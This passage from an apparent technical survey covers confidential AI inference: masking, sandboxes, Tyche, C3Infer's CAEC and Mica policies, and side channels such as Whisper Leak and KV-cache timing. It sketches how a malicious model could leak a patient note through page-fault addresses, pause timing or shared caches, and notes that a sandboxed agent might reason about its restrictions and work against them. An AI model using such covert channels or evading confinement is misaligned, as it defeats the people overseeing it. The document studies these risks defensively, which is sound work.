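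Stored vectors also undermine the checks that systems such as Soter and TSQP use to detect false results from a GPU. These systems insert test vectors with known answers into each batch. If the enclave makes its tests by combining ten stored vectors, an attacker can record two sets of batches and find the space they share, which contains the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and tamper with the other results. Saini and colleagues simulated this attack too, using artificial intermediate values drawn from a normal distribution.

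Talaria's masks have a similar weakness. The company knows P, and every mask is a mixture of P's rows. Because m is smaller than d, the company can find a nonzero table N for which PN = 0, and then

(E + SP)N = EN + S(PN) = EN

The mask is now gone, leaving d − m exact combinations of the secret values for each token. How much of the note they reveal depends on m. The paper's security argument assumes noise that fills the whole space, which SP cannot do. Setting m equal to d would fix this, but the hospital could then generally calculate the weights from P and PW. The attacks in the evaluation predate Talaria and don't remove its masks first, so their low reconstruction rates are weak evidence of protection against a company that does.

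The secrecy of the weights also depends on more than the size of P. The CVM handles both E and EW for every token, and d independent examples are enough to solve for W. Huang and colleagues propose that the provider restrict the CVM to approved software with no tools for such calculations, and the weights stay secret only if that restriction holds. They also assume that the company follows the protocol, so a company that used a cheaper model would go undetected.

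A customer who can rent a confidential GPU has little reason to accept these risks, since the whole model can run inside the protected area with a modest loss of speed. Masking remains attractive for phones, robots and other machines whose GPUs have no confidential mode, but the designer has to plan for generating fresh noise instead of reusing it.

### Sandboxes for code that nobody can inspect

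A sandbox restricts what a program can reach. Ryoan, from 2016, puts one inside an SGX enclave so that a company can process a user's data with secret code. *Chiron* (2018), which adapts Ryoan to training machine-learning models, explains that users rely on a public sandbox they can audit instead of the company's code. The enclave attests that it is running Ryoan, and Ryoan attests which tools it has loaded.

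*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes how Ryoan confines the code. The service is a fixed graph of modules, and data may travel only along its edges. A module that extracts text from a scanned note might pass the text to a summariser, but neither could open a connection of its own. Ryoan resets each sandbox after every request so that a module can't save one patient's note and leak it while handling the next. This suits a pipeline that processes one user's input at a time, but not a lasting computation on data from several parties who distrust one another.

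*Confidential Attestation* (2020) reports that Ryoan's overhead was about 100 per cent on genetic data and that its developers had to emulate some of the SGX instructions in software. Neither fact is much help in estimating the overhead on current hardware.

Erebor applies the same idea to a whole virtual machine, creating sandboxes inside Intel's CVMs. *Cabin* (2024) also confines untrusted programs within CVMs. In the hospital's case, the sandbox would hold the model server, and the rest of the CVM would control what could leave it.

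### Enclaves inside a virtual machine

Veil, published in 2023, by contrast creates enclaves inside AMD's CVMs so that a sensitive program can keep its secrets from the CVM's own operating system. The intruder in the opening example could not read the weights even with control of that operating system.

AMD's hardware supports this with four privilege levels inside a CVM, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the Reverse Map Table holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level on every memory page. When the CVM accepts a page, level 0 has full access and the other levels have none. Software can then grant permissions to less privileged levels, but never more than it has itself. A small monitor at level 0 could therefore keep a decryption key in a page that an operating system at a less privileged level can't read.

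AMD supplies a framework for such a monitor. According to *The Road to Trust* (2024), it can provide the CVM with a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements. The protected part still depends on the host, though. A virtual processor runs at only one level at a time, and *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* notes that the CVM can request a level switch from the hypervisor. The hypervisor could stop the service by not making the switch.

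These systems are hard to combine. Ghosn and colleagues point out that Veil and VeriSMo, another monitor for AMD's CVMs, both need level 0. Intel allows three inner partitions in a TDX machine but doesn't support running SGX enclaves in it. Qu and colleagues say that Arm's realms have no comparable privilege levels, so they put their scanner in the firmware.

### Boundaries inside one program

Most of these mechanisms control whole pages of memory, usually 4 KB each. CHERI, a processor design, can protect much smaller regions. An ordinary pointer is just an address, so a faulty program can add to it and reach unrelated data. A CHERI pointer also records which memory it may reach and which operations are allowed, and the processor checks these limits on every use. A program can narrow these rights but cannot forge wider ones.

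If the service gave its text parser a pointer to one 6,000-byte note, the parser could not read byte 6,001, even if a decryption key were stored next to the note. This limit protects the rest of the program from a faulty or malicious component. It provides encapsulation only if the component also has no access to the network or to any shared memory from which another part of the program might send the note on.

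Sirius, a system for Arm's older TrustZone technology, controls the flow of data with labels. In *Enclave-Aware Compartmentalization and Secure Sharing with Sirius* (2020), Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy allow secret information to move from α to β only if

S_α ⊆ S_β

where S is the set of secrecy tags on each thread, file or connection. A thread that has read something tagged "patient note" needs that tag itself, and can no longer write to a network connection without it. Only a thread with authority over the tag can remove it. The rule follows the data, so it still applies after the parser has copied the note into another file.

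Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy examined 41 open-source applications that used enclaves and found that none had even simple access control of this sort. Adding Sirius to a web server, with the server's cryptographic code and stored keys in separate compartments, reduced performance by about 10.8 per cent. The labels don't prevent leaks through timing or shared caches, and they give the wrong protection if a programmer sets them incorrectly.

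| System | What it creates | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | A sandbox in an SGX enclave | The user's data | The service's secret code and the host |
| Erebor | A sandbox in an Intel CVM | Data given to the confined program | That program |
| Veil | An enclave in an AMD CVM | A sensitive program and its secrets | The CVM's operating system |
| CHERI | Limits on each pointer | The rest of a program's memory | A faulty or malicious component |
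| Sirius | Labelled compartments | Tagged data | Threads without the right tags |

### Tyche's security domains

The model server must not leak the hospital's note, and the hospital must not read the model company's weights. To get both protections with existing tools, they could put a monitor like Veil and a separate sandbox in one CVM, but the hospital would then have to attest every layer and make sure that the monitor offered no way around the sandbox.

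Tyche replaces the layers with one small monitor that runs beneath all other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's hypervisor. That software runs in security domains, each with a stated set of memory, processor cores and devices. A domain can create others inside itself, so the same mechanism can serve as a sandbox, an enclave or a CVM.

Access depends on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that the monitor issues and tracks. A domain that holds a capability for a region of memory can carve out part of the region, which takes that part away from its current holder, or alias it, which lets both parties use it. Memory counts as exclusive only if an unbroken series of carves leads back to the machine's original memory, so no one can add a second reader unnoticed.

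Suppose the provider's hypervisor grants 16 GB of memory to the hospital's CVM. The hypervisor can no longer read that memory. The CVM then grants 4 GB of it to the model server and loses access to that part. A domain can always revoke a grant it made and get the memory back, which the provider needs to manage the machine. The monitor can erase the memory before returning it, and revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it.

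The creator of a new domain seals it before it runs. Sealing fixes the domain's settings, including whether it may receive new capabilities later. If the model server could still receive them, it could start out confined and then accept memory shared with the hypervisor.

Ghosn and colleagues built the inference service from three nested domains. Only the hypervisor and the hospital's CVM can reach the network buffers, and the CVM has a separate private channel to the model server.

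| Memory | Hypervisor | Hospital's CVM | Model server | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network buffers | yes | yes | no | Encrypted notes, summaries and weights |
| CVM's private memory | no | yes | no | Decrypted notes and summaries |
| Private channel | no | yes | yes | Decrypted notes and summaries, encrypted weights |
| Server's private memory | no | no | yes | Decrypted weights and working data |

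The model company first checks an attestation that the server's memory is exclusive, then supplies the encrypted model. The hospital's note arrives through the network buffers. The CVM, which acts as the gateway and is the only compartment that may exchange data with the outside, decrypts the note and puts it in the private channel. The server reads it there and writes back a summary, which the CVM encrypts and sends out.

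Even if the server's code is written to steal the note, it can only send the note back to the hospital. The hospital therefore needs to verify only how the domains connect, and doesn't need to read the server's code. This lets the company keep its serving software private too, whereas the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires that every party be able to audit the program that handles the secrets.

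The evidence consists of a measurement of the monitor and its public key, signed by the machine's TPM, and a report on the domains, signed by the monitor. The report lists each domain's memory, marks it as shared or exclusive, and specifies which registers another domain may read when an interrupt stops the program. Otherwise, parts of the note could leak through registers despite the memory checks.

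### What the 2 per cent figure covers

The inference service ran about 2 per cent slower than the same program on ordinary Linux. The test measured the speed of generating 1,000 tokens with a compressed version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, running in four threads on an Intel Core i7-10700 desktop processor with no GPU. Most of the work took place inside one domain, so the program rarely had to switch between domains, which takes about 1.2 microseconds each time.

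A service that exchanges many small messages can lose more performance. The Redis database had about 40 per cent lower throughput in both ordinary virtual machines and Tyche's than when it ran directly on the hardware. Sending requests in groups of 30 reduced the loss to 15 per cent. Most of the loss comes from network handling that any virtual machine needs, but it would still affect the hospital.

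Ghosn and colleagues also found that the model ran ten times faster under Tyche than in an SGX enclave. The comparison overstates Tyche's advantage, because the old SGX hardware had 94 MB of protected memory and the model needed about 4 GB. They expect newer versions of SGX to do better. They leave secure GPU access for future work, so the result is not evidence about a large model spread over several GPUs.

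The monitor and its code for Intel processors come to about 10,000 lines of Rust. That is small enough to review carefully, but a flaw in it could expose both the notes and the weights. Tyche also doesn't track the caches and other processor parts that domains share. A malicious server might use them to pass the contents of a note to a cooperating program on the same machine, although giving each domain its own cores would make this harder.

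Physical attacks are outside Tyche's threat model, and the prototype doesn't encrypt memory. Someone who attached a probe to the memory modules could read the note directly, without the ciphertext dictionaries that TEE.fail needed. Encrypting all memory in hardware would help, but it would add overhead that the 2 per cent figure doesn't include. Ghosn and colleagues suggest running the monitor inside a TDX machine instead, which would add Intel's memory encryption but limit the service to three inner domains.

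## Controlling and attesting the channels between enclaves

Tyche confines the model server by controlling which memory it shares, but to use Tyche, a cloud provider would have to run a new monitor beneath its own hypervisor. C3Infer, a project at Imperial College London, tries to achieve similar confinement by extending firmware that Arm's CCA already relies on. The name stands for compartmentalised, confidential and certified AI inference. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi lead the project, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helps to fund it. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists C3Infer among 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000.

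The c3infer project's central idea is that confidentiality should depend on limiting which components can communicate, with evidence that those limits are in force, and not only on keeping the trusted code small. Its web page, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, describes this idea and lists a position paper and two systems, CAEC and Mica.

### Is a small TCB the right goal?

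Ghosn and Kogias (2025), in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, argue that judging an enclave by the size of its TCB has failed in practice. Security engineers often use this measure because less code is easier to check, but Ghosn and Kogias reviewed recent research and found no work that fully verified all the code inside a TEE, including the application and the software beneath it. Auditing is also impractical, since any useful program depends on libraries that depend on other libraries, and all of them keep changing. Most customers now prefer CVMs, despite their much larger TCB.

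The hospital mainly wants to keep its notes secret. Ghosn and Kogias therefore propose limiting what the code can do, so that nobody has to work out everything it might do. A library that multiplies matrices doesn't need a network connection, a disk or the right to call the hypervisor. If the hardware and firmware block all three, the library cannot leak the notes directly, however large or badly written it is.

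In their slides, Ghosn and Kogias apply this to a model in one TEE that can communicate only with a second TEE, which handles the network. The size of the model's TEE then doesn't matter for confidentiality. They trace the idea to Butler Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, which is how to let a program process secret data without letting it pass the data on.

Their main evidence is a group of attacks called Ahoi. A malicious host sends an enclave false interrupts, the signals that normally tell a processor something needs attention. The attacks worked against full operating systems in AMD's CVMs and against much smaller software in SGX. The smaller software's developers had written simplified interrupt handlers without always considering how a host might abuse them.

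Ahoi shows that a small TCB is not enough, but size still matters, because some component has to receive network packets and handle interrupts, and a short program for that job is easier to get right than a long one. Ghosn and Kogias assume that every attack on a TEE starts with an interaction between the TEE and untrusted code. The memory interposers described earlier are an exception, because they don't use any of the enclave's software interfaces.

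"Confidential and Certified AI Inference with Compartmentalised Enclaves" describes two ways to restrict communication between components. A trusted intermediary can inspect every message, much like the monitors that run at AMD's most privileged level. Alternatively, trusted firmware can set up a fixed group of channels and then not intervene while the components use them. C3Infer takes the second approach, which works best if two enclaves can share memory that the host cannot read. Standard CVMs can't share memory this way.

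### CAEC: memory that two realms can share

If the hospital's gateway and the model run in separate standard CVMs on one machine, the only memory they can both use is also accessible to the host. The gateway must therefore encrypt each note before copying it into that shared memory, and the model's CVM must copy the note into its own memory and decrypt it.

CAEC adds confidential shared memory, which two or more realms can access but the hypervisor and all other realms cannot. Arm's hardware already allows this, because every realm's memory carries the same tag, but the standard RMM does not let one realm use a granule that another is using. CAEC's RMM allows it if both realms have agreed, and keeps a table for each realm listing its shared regions and their permissions.

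Suppose the hospital's gateway needs to share a region with the model's realm. The hospital first obtains an attestation report for the model's realm, and the model company does the same for the gateway. Each report contains an identifier that the RMM assigned to that realm. After checking the report, each owner gives the other realm's identifier to its own realm.

The gateway then requests a shared region of a certain size from the RMM, and the hypervisor supplies the memory. The gateway lists the model's realm as a permitted user and sets whether it can only read the region or also write to it. The model's realm must reserve an address range of the same size and request access. The RMM checks that both sides have agreed, then maps the same physical memory into the model's realm. The gateway can later withdraw access, and the model's realm cannot grant access to others.

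The standard RMM recognises a realm by the physical address of its main record, and the hypervisor chooses that address. A malicious hypervisor could therefore shut down the realm that the hospital had checked and start another at the same address. CAEC prevents this by giving every new realm a fresh identifier, so the replacement's identifier would not match the original's.

AMD's SEV-SNP can't support this kind of sharing without new hardware, because its Reverse Map Table allows only one owner per page. Intel's TDX appears to have no such hardware limit, but Intel would have to change its trusted module. A hospital therefore can't get CAEC's protection from the AMD and Intel CVMs that cloud providers rent out now.

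### What shared memory saves

Abdollahi and colleagues compared sending messages between two realms through CAEC with sending encrypted messages through memory the host could read. CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than the version encrypted with OpenSSL, and 4.5 to 200 times fewer than the one encrypted with Mbed TLS. The advantage grew with message size. Unencrypted messages in host-readable memory were as fast as CAEC's, so the whole saving came from avoiding encryption.

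Several realms can also share one copy of a model. The researchers measured how much memory two or three realms needed to answer ten prompts without stalling or running out.

| Model | Realms | Separate copies | Shared copy | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 960 MB | 800 MB | 16.6% |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 1,440 MB | 1,110 MB | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2 | 5,200 MB | 3,530 MB | 32.3% |
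| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3 | 7,800 MB | 4,330 MB | 44.4% |

Putting GPT-2's weights in shared rather than private memory did not slow it down. It took an average of 13.4 seconds to answer in both cases.

Published figures for the size of CAEC's firmware changes differ. A poster by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, *Confidential, Attestable, and Efficient Inter-CVM Communication with Arm CCA*, gives about 4 per cent. The final version of the paper, from July 2026, gives 6 per cent, which matches its count of 1,825 lines added to an RMM of about 29,000 lines.

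CAEC controls who can join a region but doesn't provide encapsulation, so the model's realm could still copy the note into memory it shares with the host. The hospital therefore has to trust the software in that realm. The model company has a similar problem if it shares its weights with a realm the hospital controls.

### Mica: a policy for each realm

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses Mica to remove this need for mutual trust. Each realm gives the RMM a policy listing the channels the realm may use, and the RMM enforces the policy from outside the realm. The hospital can then let the model read a note without also letting it contact the host.

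The threat model assumes that a component may do anything it can to leak data, including cooperating with the cloud provider. It also assumes that each component does the job its vendor advertises, so Mica does not test whether the summaries are accurate.

| Part of the policy | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peer (another realm in the service) | Hash of its attestation report, optional | Requires a particular initial version of that realm |
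| Peer | Gateway: true or false | States whether the peer may use memory that the host can read |
| Peer | Strict: true or false | If true, the peer may have only the channels listed in this policy |
| Memory channel | Protected or unprotected | Excludes the host from the memory or admits it |
| Memory channel | Size and access rights | States who may read, write or execute the contents |
| Memory channel | "Any" entry, with an optional limit | Lets realms that the policy doesn't name join the channel |
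| Switch to the host | Allow, scrub or block | Passes on the event, hides its details first, or drops it |

The last row covers a less obvious way for data to leave a realm. A realm's processor hands control to the host when software in the realm makes certain calls or accesses an address that has no memory behind it. In the second case, the host learns the address. A malicious model could leak a patient's name by accessing a different address for each letter. Mica can block such an event or remove the address before the host sees it. It blocks every kind of event that the policy doesn't mention, but it can still let through a timer event with its data removed, so that a realm can't occupy a processor core forever.

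The strict setting controls where data can go beyond a realm's immediate neighbour. If the hospital shares a note with a guardrail, it also needs to know where the guardrail can send that note. A strict guardrail can have only the channels that appear in the hospital's policy. If the next component is also strict, the policy has to describe that component's channels too, and so on along the chain.

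A policy can leave a peer non-strict, which lets the peer's vendor add connections without consulting the other parties. This makes maintenance easier but can let data leak. Suppose a model company serves two hospitals from one realm, which has no access to the host. A malicious model could retain text from the first hospital's note and pass it to the second hospital's software, which could send it out through its own gateway. The first hospital can prevent this by marking the model as strict, so that it can't have a channel to anyone else.

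### A worked example with a guardrail

Al Sadi and colleagues built a service from four realms. An agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, handles the user's task. A guardrail checks the agent's prompts and the model's answers against a set of rules. A network realm is the only gateway. The permitted channels form a line:

model ↔ guardrail ↔ agent ↔ network gateway ↔ host

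In a hospital, the doctor's question and the patient's note would arrive through the network gateway. The agent would prepare a prompt and pass it to the guardrail, which would check it and forward it to the model. The answer would return by the same route.

Without policies, each of the four realms can use memory that the host can read, but after all four have joined under their policies, only the network gateway can use such memory.

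| Realm | Direct access to host-readable memory before | Direct access after | Realms it may communicate with after | Shortest route to the host after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | yes | no | Guardrail | Guardrail, agent, network gateway |
| Guardrail | yes | no | Model, agent | Agent, network gateway |
| Agent | yes | no | Guardrail, network gateway | Network gateway |
| Network gateway | yes | yes | Agent | Direct |

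Each realm can be treated as a node in a graph and each permitted channel as an edge. Before the policies apply, four edges lead to the host, so the hospital has to trust four sets of software not to leak. Once they apply, only one of these edges remains, and removing the network gateway from the graph would leave no path from the note to the host.

The same check can find a mistake in a more complicated service. Al Sadi and colleagues described Mica's policy language in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal description for cases that break a stated rule. Their translator turns policy files into Alloy's notation, and a developer can then use Alloy to check whether any path connects a particular realm to the host. Alloy checks the design of the policies, so it would not find a bug in the firmware that enforces them.

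Encrypting the messages between realms would not by itself stop the agent from opening another link directly to the model and avoiding the guardrail. Mica makes such a link impossible, so every prompt and answer must pass through the guardrail. Whether the guardrail recognises a forbidden prompt or answer still depends on its own code.

Enforcing the limits from outside may also help with agents. Al Sadi and colleagues argue that a sandbox inside the agent's own enclave may expose the restrictions to the agent, which raises the risk that it will reason about them and work against them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and an agent under Mica could still discover by trial and error that it has only two channels.

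### How the firmware checks a policy

A realm needs the host's help to start, so it begins without a policy and with normal access to the host. The host has already set aside the memory for the protected channels, but the RMM doesn't yet let the realm read or write it.

When the realm uploads its policy, the RMM stops the host from changing the realm's memory layout and disconnects any host-readable memory that the policy doesn't list. It then checks that every protected channel in the policy matches a shared region of the right size, and that no physical page appears twice. A page with two addresses could have different permissions at each, which would let a realm write to memory it should only read.

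Next, the RMM follows the new realm's channels to other realms. It puts them in a queue, takes the first one and identifies the realm at the other end, either by its attestation hash or by finding which realm shares the same physical pages. It compares the two realms' policies, checking the channel's size, type and permissions and what each realm requires of the other. It then adds the other realm's channels to the queue and repeats the process until it has checked every channel it can reach.

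Suppose the network gateway, agent and guardrail have already joined, and the agent's policy requires a strict model that is not a gateway. The model company adds a small diagnostic log to its realm, in memory shared with the host, and includes this channel in the model's policy. The RMM follows the guardrail's channel to the agent, finds that the agent's policy forbids the log, and terminates the model's realm before the model receives any notes.

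The company could also leave the log out of the policy. The RMM would then disconnect that memory, and the model could join but would have nowhere to write the log.

If every check succeeds, the RMM enables the channels and adds a hash of the policy to the realm's extensible measurements. The policy can't change after that. To add a channel, the company would have to start a new realm with a new policy, and the group would need a fresh attestation.

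A realm is unrestricted until the upload, so the model company can attest its realm beforehand and deliver the key to its weights over an ordinary encrypted connection. The hospital, however, must not send any notes until all the policies are in force.

### Attesting the group

A standard attestation report describes one realm. With four reports, the hospital could establish that the model, guardrail, agent and gateway had started with the expected software, but it would not know how they were connected or whether the model also had a channel to the host.

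Mica's group report covers all realms connected by active channels. It contains each realm's normal attestation evidence and policy, and marks each channel as active or inactive. The RMM hashes the contents and signs the hash. The report also includes the hospital's challenge. Any realm in the group can request the report, but only a gateway can send it to the hospital.

The hospital's software would verify the signature, compare the RMM's measurement with an approved version, and check the graph for unwanted paths to the host. It would also need to check the gateway's measurement, since the gateway can read the note and communicate with the outside. Confidentiality would not require it to check the code of the model or agent. If the hospital cares which model produces its summaries, though, the software would also need to check the model's measurement and a hash of the weights.

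A group report becomes invalid if one of the realms stops, the machine restarts or someone restores a saved copy of a realm. The remaining realms must then form a new group and obtain another report. This prevents the host from quietly replacing the approved model after the hospital has checked it.

The report is less informative about changes inside the gateway. Al Sadi and colleagues let a trusted component update its own rules, such as the list of websites an agent may visit, while it runs. These updates don't change the channels, so a hospital that cares about the list would need separate evidence of each one.

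### What the tests measured

CCA processors are not yet widely available, so the researchers used substitutes. They ran the speed tests on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small development board with eight Arm cores and 16 GB of memory. OpenCCA, the research software on the board, imitates the realm world without the hardware checks that would protect a real realm. The results therefore estimate speed but do not measure the strength of the isolation.

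| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Code added to the RMM | 3,723 lines, or 7% |
| Extra time to start a realm | 2–4% |
| Uploading and checking a policy | about 1.5 seconds |
| Setting up a protected channel | about 0.06 seconds per page |
| Setting up a channel the host can read | about 0.012 seconds per page |
| Attesting a group of two realms | 246 milliseconds |
| Attesting a group of three realms | 598 milliseconds |
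| Message delay compared with encrypted messages | 2.5 to 14.5 times lower |

Most of these overheads occur only once. After the RMM has approved a channel, the realms read and write the shared memory directly, and Mica does no further work per message.

Channel set-up time could become a problem for larger services. The test used channels of 64 pages, or 256 KB, which would take about 3.8 seconds to set up at the reported rate. The sample policy in the paper defines a 64 MB channel, which would take about 16 minutes at the same rate. The real time might be much shorter if part of the measured time doesn't depend on the channel's size. Abdollahi and colleagues found that the basic firmware operation that maps a page takes about 10 microseconds, which suggests that most of the delay comes from elsewhere in Mica's prototype.

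Attestation also gets much slower as the group grows, because the prototype rescans its table of shared memory for each report, and the scan time grows with the square of the number of entries. Al Sadi and colleagues plan a more efficient search. They did not report a time for a group of four, the size of the guardrail example.

The lower message delay would help a service that moves large amounts of data between realms, such as video. The hospital would hardly notice the time saved, because a patient note is only a few kilobytes and a language model may take several seconds to summarise it. The 14.5-fold figure may also overstate the gain. One of the encrypted versions in the test used PBKDF2, a deliberately slow way to derive a key, whereas a well-designed service would derive its key once and reuse it.

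The 7 per cent increase in firmware is measured against a newer and apparently much larger RMM than the one CAEC extended. If the percentage is right, the newer version has about 53,000 lines. TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes* list new support for attached devices and hardware memory encryption, so the trusted firmware is growing for reasons unrelated to Mica.

### What ran only in an emulator

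The researchers ran the guardrail service in QEMU, a program that imitates a CCA machine in software. The whole system had only 3 GB of memory, which limited the number and size of the realms. The test shows that Mica's policies can describe and enforce the arrangement, but gives no figures for the speed of the complete service.

They also ran two simpler agents there, one with a local model and one without, and a service that checks videos for nudity. In the video service, data moves in one direction from the gateway to an encoder, then to the checker and back to the gateway. A malicious encoder can see the whole video but can only pass its output to the checker. The encoder and the checking model are open-source programs that ran unmodified.

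None of the tests used a GPU, and adding one would be awkward. The host can access the bounce buffer in NVIDIA's current confidential mode, and the driver that encrypts the data would run in the model's realm, which Mica treats as untrusted. A malicious model could write the note to the buffer unencrypted. Under Mica's rules, a realm that used such a buffer would have to be a gateway, and the hospital would again have to trust the realm's software.

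TDISP would remove the need for the buffer, and Arm plans to let realms give devices direct access to their memory. The policy language would also have to cover what the GPU can access, since a GPU that served two customers could carry data between them.

Mica also requires all the realms in a group to run on one machine. A large model spread over several machines would need a gateway on each one and encrypted connections between the gateways. The hospital would also need a way to combine the groups' reports.

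### What the hospital still has to trust

Al Sadi and colleagues estimate that Mica makes the trusted part of the application two to three times smaller than in standard CCA, where every communicating realm must be trustworthy. The gateway, the RMM, the Monitor and the processor remain in the TCB.

The gateway is the most exposed part of the service because it decrypts the notes, handles packets from the network and responds to interrupts from the host. An attack like Ahoi could therefore still target it and, if successful, expose every note that passed through. But the hospital can concentrate its audits on this one component. Ghosn and Kogias suggest that a trusted network card could do some of the gateway's work by encrypting and filtering all of a server's traffic, but the hospital would then depend on the card's manufacturer and firmware.

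A fault in the RMM could be worse, because the same firmware separates the realms, enforces the policies and signs the evidence. Someone who stole the processor's attestation key could also forge a group report with a graph that looks safe. Mica does not protect against physical attacks like those that extracted Intel's keys.

The permitted channels also limit the thesis. If the gateway encrypts every answer for the hospital and sends it nowhere else, a malicious model can put the whole note in its answer and still reveal it only to the hospital. But an agent that can search the web might need to ask a drug database about warfarin, and it could include the patient's name in the query. It could also encode the name in the order of several innocent-looking queries. Mica forces all of these queries through the gateway, which can check their destinations and perhaps their contents, but Mica cannot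 track which words came from the note.

For an agent, the hospital therefore has to decide which outside services may receive data and what the gateway should let through. A short list of trusted destinations gives strong protection but makes the agent less useful. If the agent has open web access, confidentiality depends heavily on how well the gateway recognises secrets in ordinary-looking requests, which is much harder to verify than a four-node graph.

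Mica's threat model also excludes leaks through timing and through processor parts that realms share, such as caches. The RMM can hide why a realm has handed control to the host, but the host can still detect when it happened. A malicious model could pause briefly to signal a 0 and longer to signal a 1. Al Sadi and colleagues suggest, as a best-effort measure, that the RMM could limit the rate of these handovers or add noise. As with Tyche, the model could also use a shared cache to signal to another program on the machine.

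## What still leaks through outputs, timing and shared caches

A model that signals to the host with short and long pauses sends one bit per pause, because the host can distinguish only two lengths. If the host could distinguish eight lengths, each pause could carry three bits. In general, a signal with k distinguishable values carries at most log₂ k bits, and n such signals carry at most n log₂ k bits.

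The same limit applies to unintended leaks. Suppose the hospital's gateway returns each summary as one encrypted message of up to 4,096 bytes. Anyone on the network can see the message's length, which reveals at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the summary. If the gateway pads every message to one of four sizes, the length reveals at most 2 bits. However, the limit doesn't measure how sensitive those bits are, and a single bit can disclose whether a patient has HIV.

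Outputs, timing and shared caches still leak information even when the isolation works as designed. How much an observer can learn, and what, depends on their vantage point.

### Watching the network

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but adds only a small constant to the length of each message. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record message sizes and delays that track the answer token by token. Running the model in an enclave doesn't change this, because the encrypted answer still crosses the same network.

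In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these recordings reveal the topic of a question. They sent each of 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and added random spaces to every question to avoid effects from the providers' caches. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and delays, and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

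They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 per cent if the classifier ranks every conversation about money laundering above all the others. In their results table, classifiers scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models, although they write in the text that 17 were above 98. Scores were between 82 and 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models and between 71 and 78 for Amazon's Nova models.

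A real eavesdropper would have to search through far more unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could still catch 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. The tests were too small to support that projection. If the eavesdropper catches 20 per cent, one false alarm in every 50,000 unrelated conversations is enough to make half of the flagged conversations innocent, and the tests had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model. The researchers advise a conservative reading. Picking out one diagnosis from a hospital's traffic may also be harder than picking out money laundering from general questions, because all of the hospital's traffic is medical.

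They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99 per cent against them. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers reported the problem. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

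A simpler option for the hospital is not to stream. The doctor waits a few seconds longer, and an eavesdropper sees one padded message instead of hundreds of small ones. The total response time can still reveal information. In earlier work that McDonald and Bar Or summarise, researchers used it to infer the language of a translation, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. To prevent this, the gateway would have to hold each summary until one of a few fixed times.

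Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, gives an observer another signal. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in one step and keeps the correct ones, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. If a step can produce between one and five tokens, an observer who counts them learns at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per step.

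Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide how many tokens a message contains. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an eavesdropper can identify prompts and responses with more than 50 per cent accuracy despite this padding. The service could pad each message to the size of the largest possible step, which uses more bandwidth, or turn off speculative decoding and answer more slowly.

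### Sharing a server with other customers

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token and stores them in the KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored values and start answering sooner. This saves a lot of computation when many prompts begin with the same long instructions.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why the reuse crosses from one customer to another. The server divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and looks up each block by a chained hash:

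hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

Nothing in this formula identifies the customer. If a stranger sends the same opening text as the hospital, the server finds the hospital's blocks, and the stranger can tell from the quick reply that someone has already sent that text. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because one program inside the enclave serves both customers.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) measured this signal in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. The study compared 50 cached and 50 uncached requests for each of four models, first on a single machine and then between a home connection and a remote server. In both settings, a simple time threshold separated cached from uncached requests without error. In a simulation, the separation persisted under random network delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds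 but weakened at 500 milliseconds.

The same tests exposed a more direct failure in llama.cpp's feature for saving and restoring the state of a conversation. The server required a valid key to use the feature, but did not check whether the key belonged to the customer who had saved the conversation. With the feature switched on, a second customer restored the first customer's conversation in all 200 trials. When asked to continue, the model repeated a secret from that conversation in 126 of the trials.

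| Model | First token, cached | First token, uncached | Secret repeated after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 318 ms | 2,998 ms | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 ms | 1,150 ms | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 20 ms | 786 ms | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 35 ms | 980 ms | 1 of 50 |

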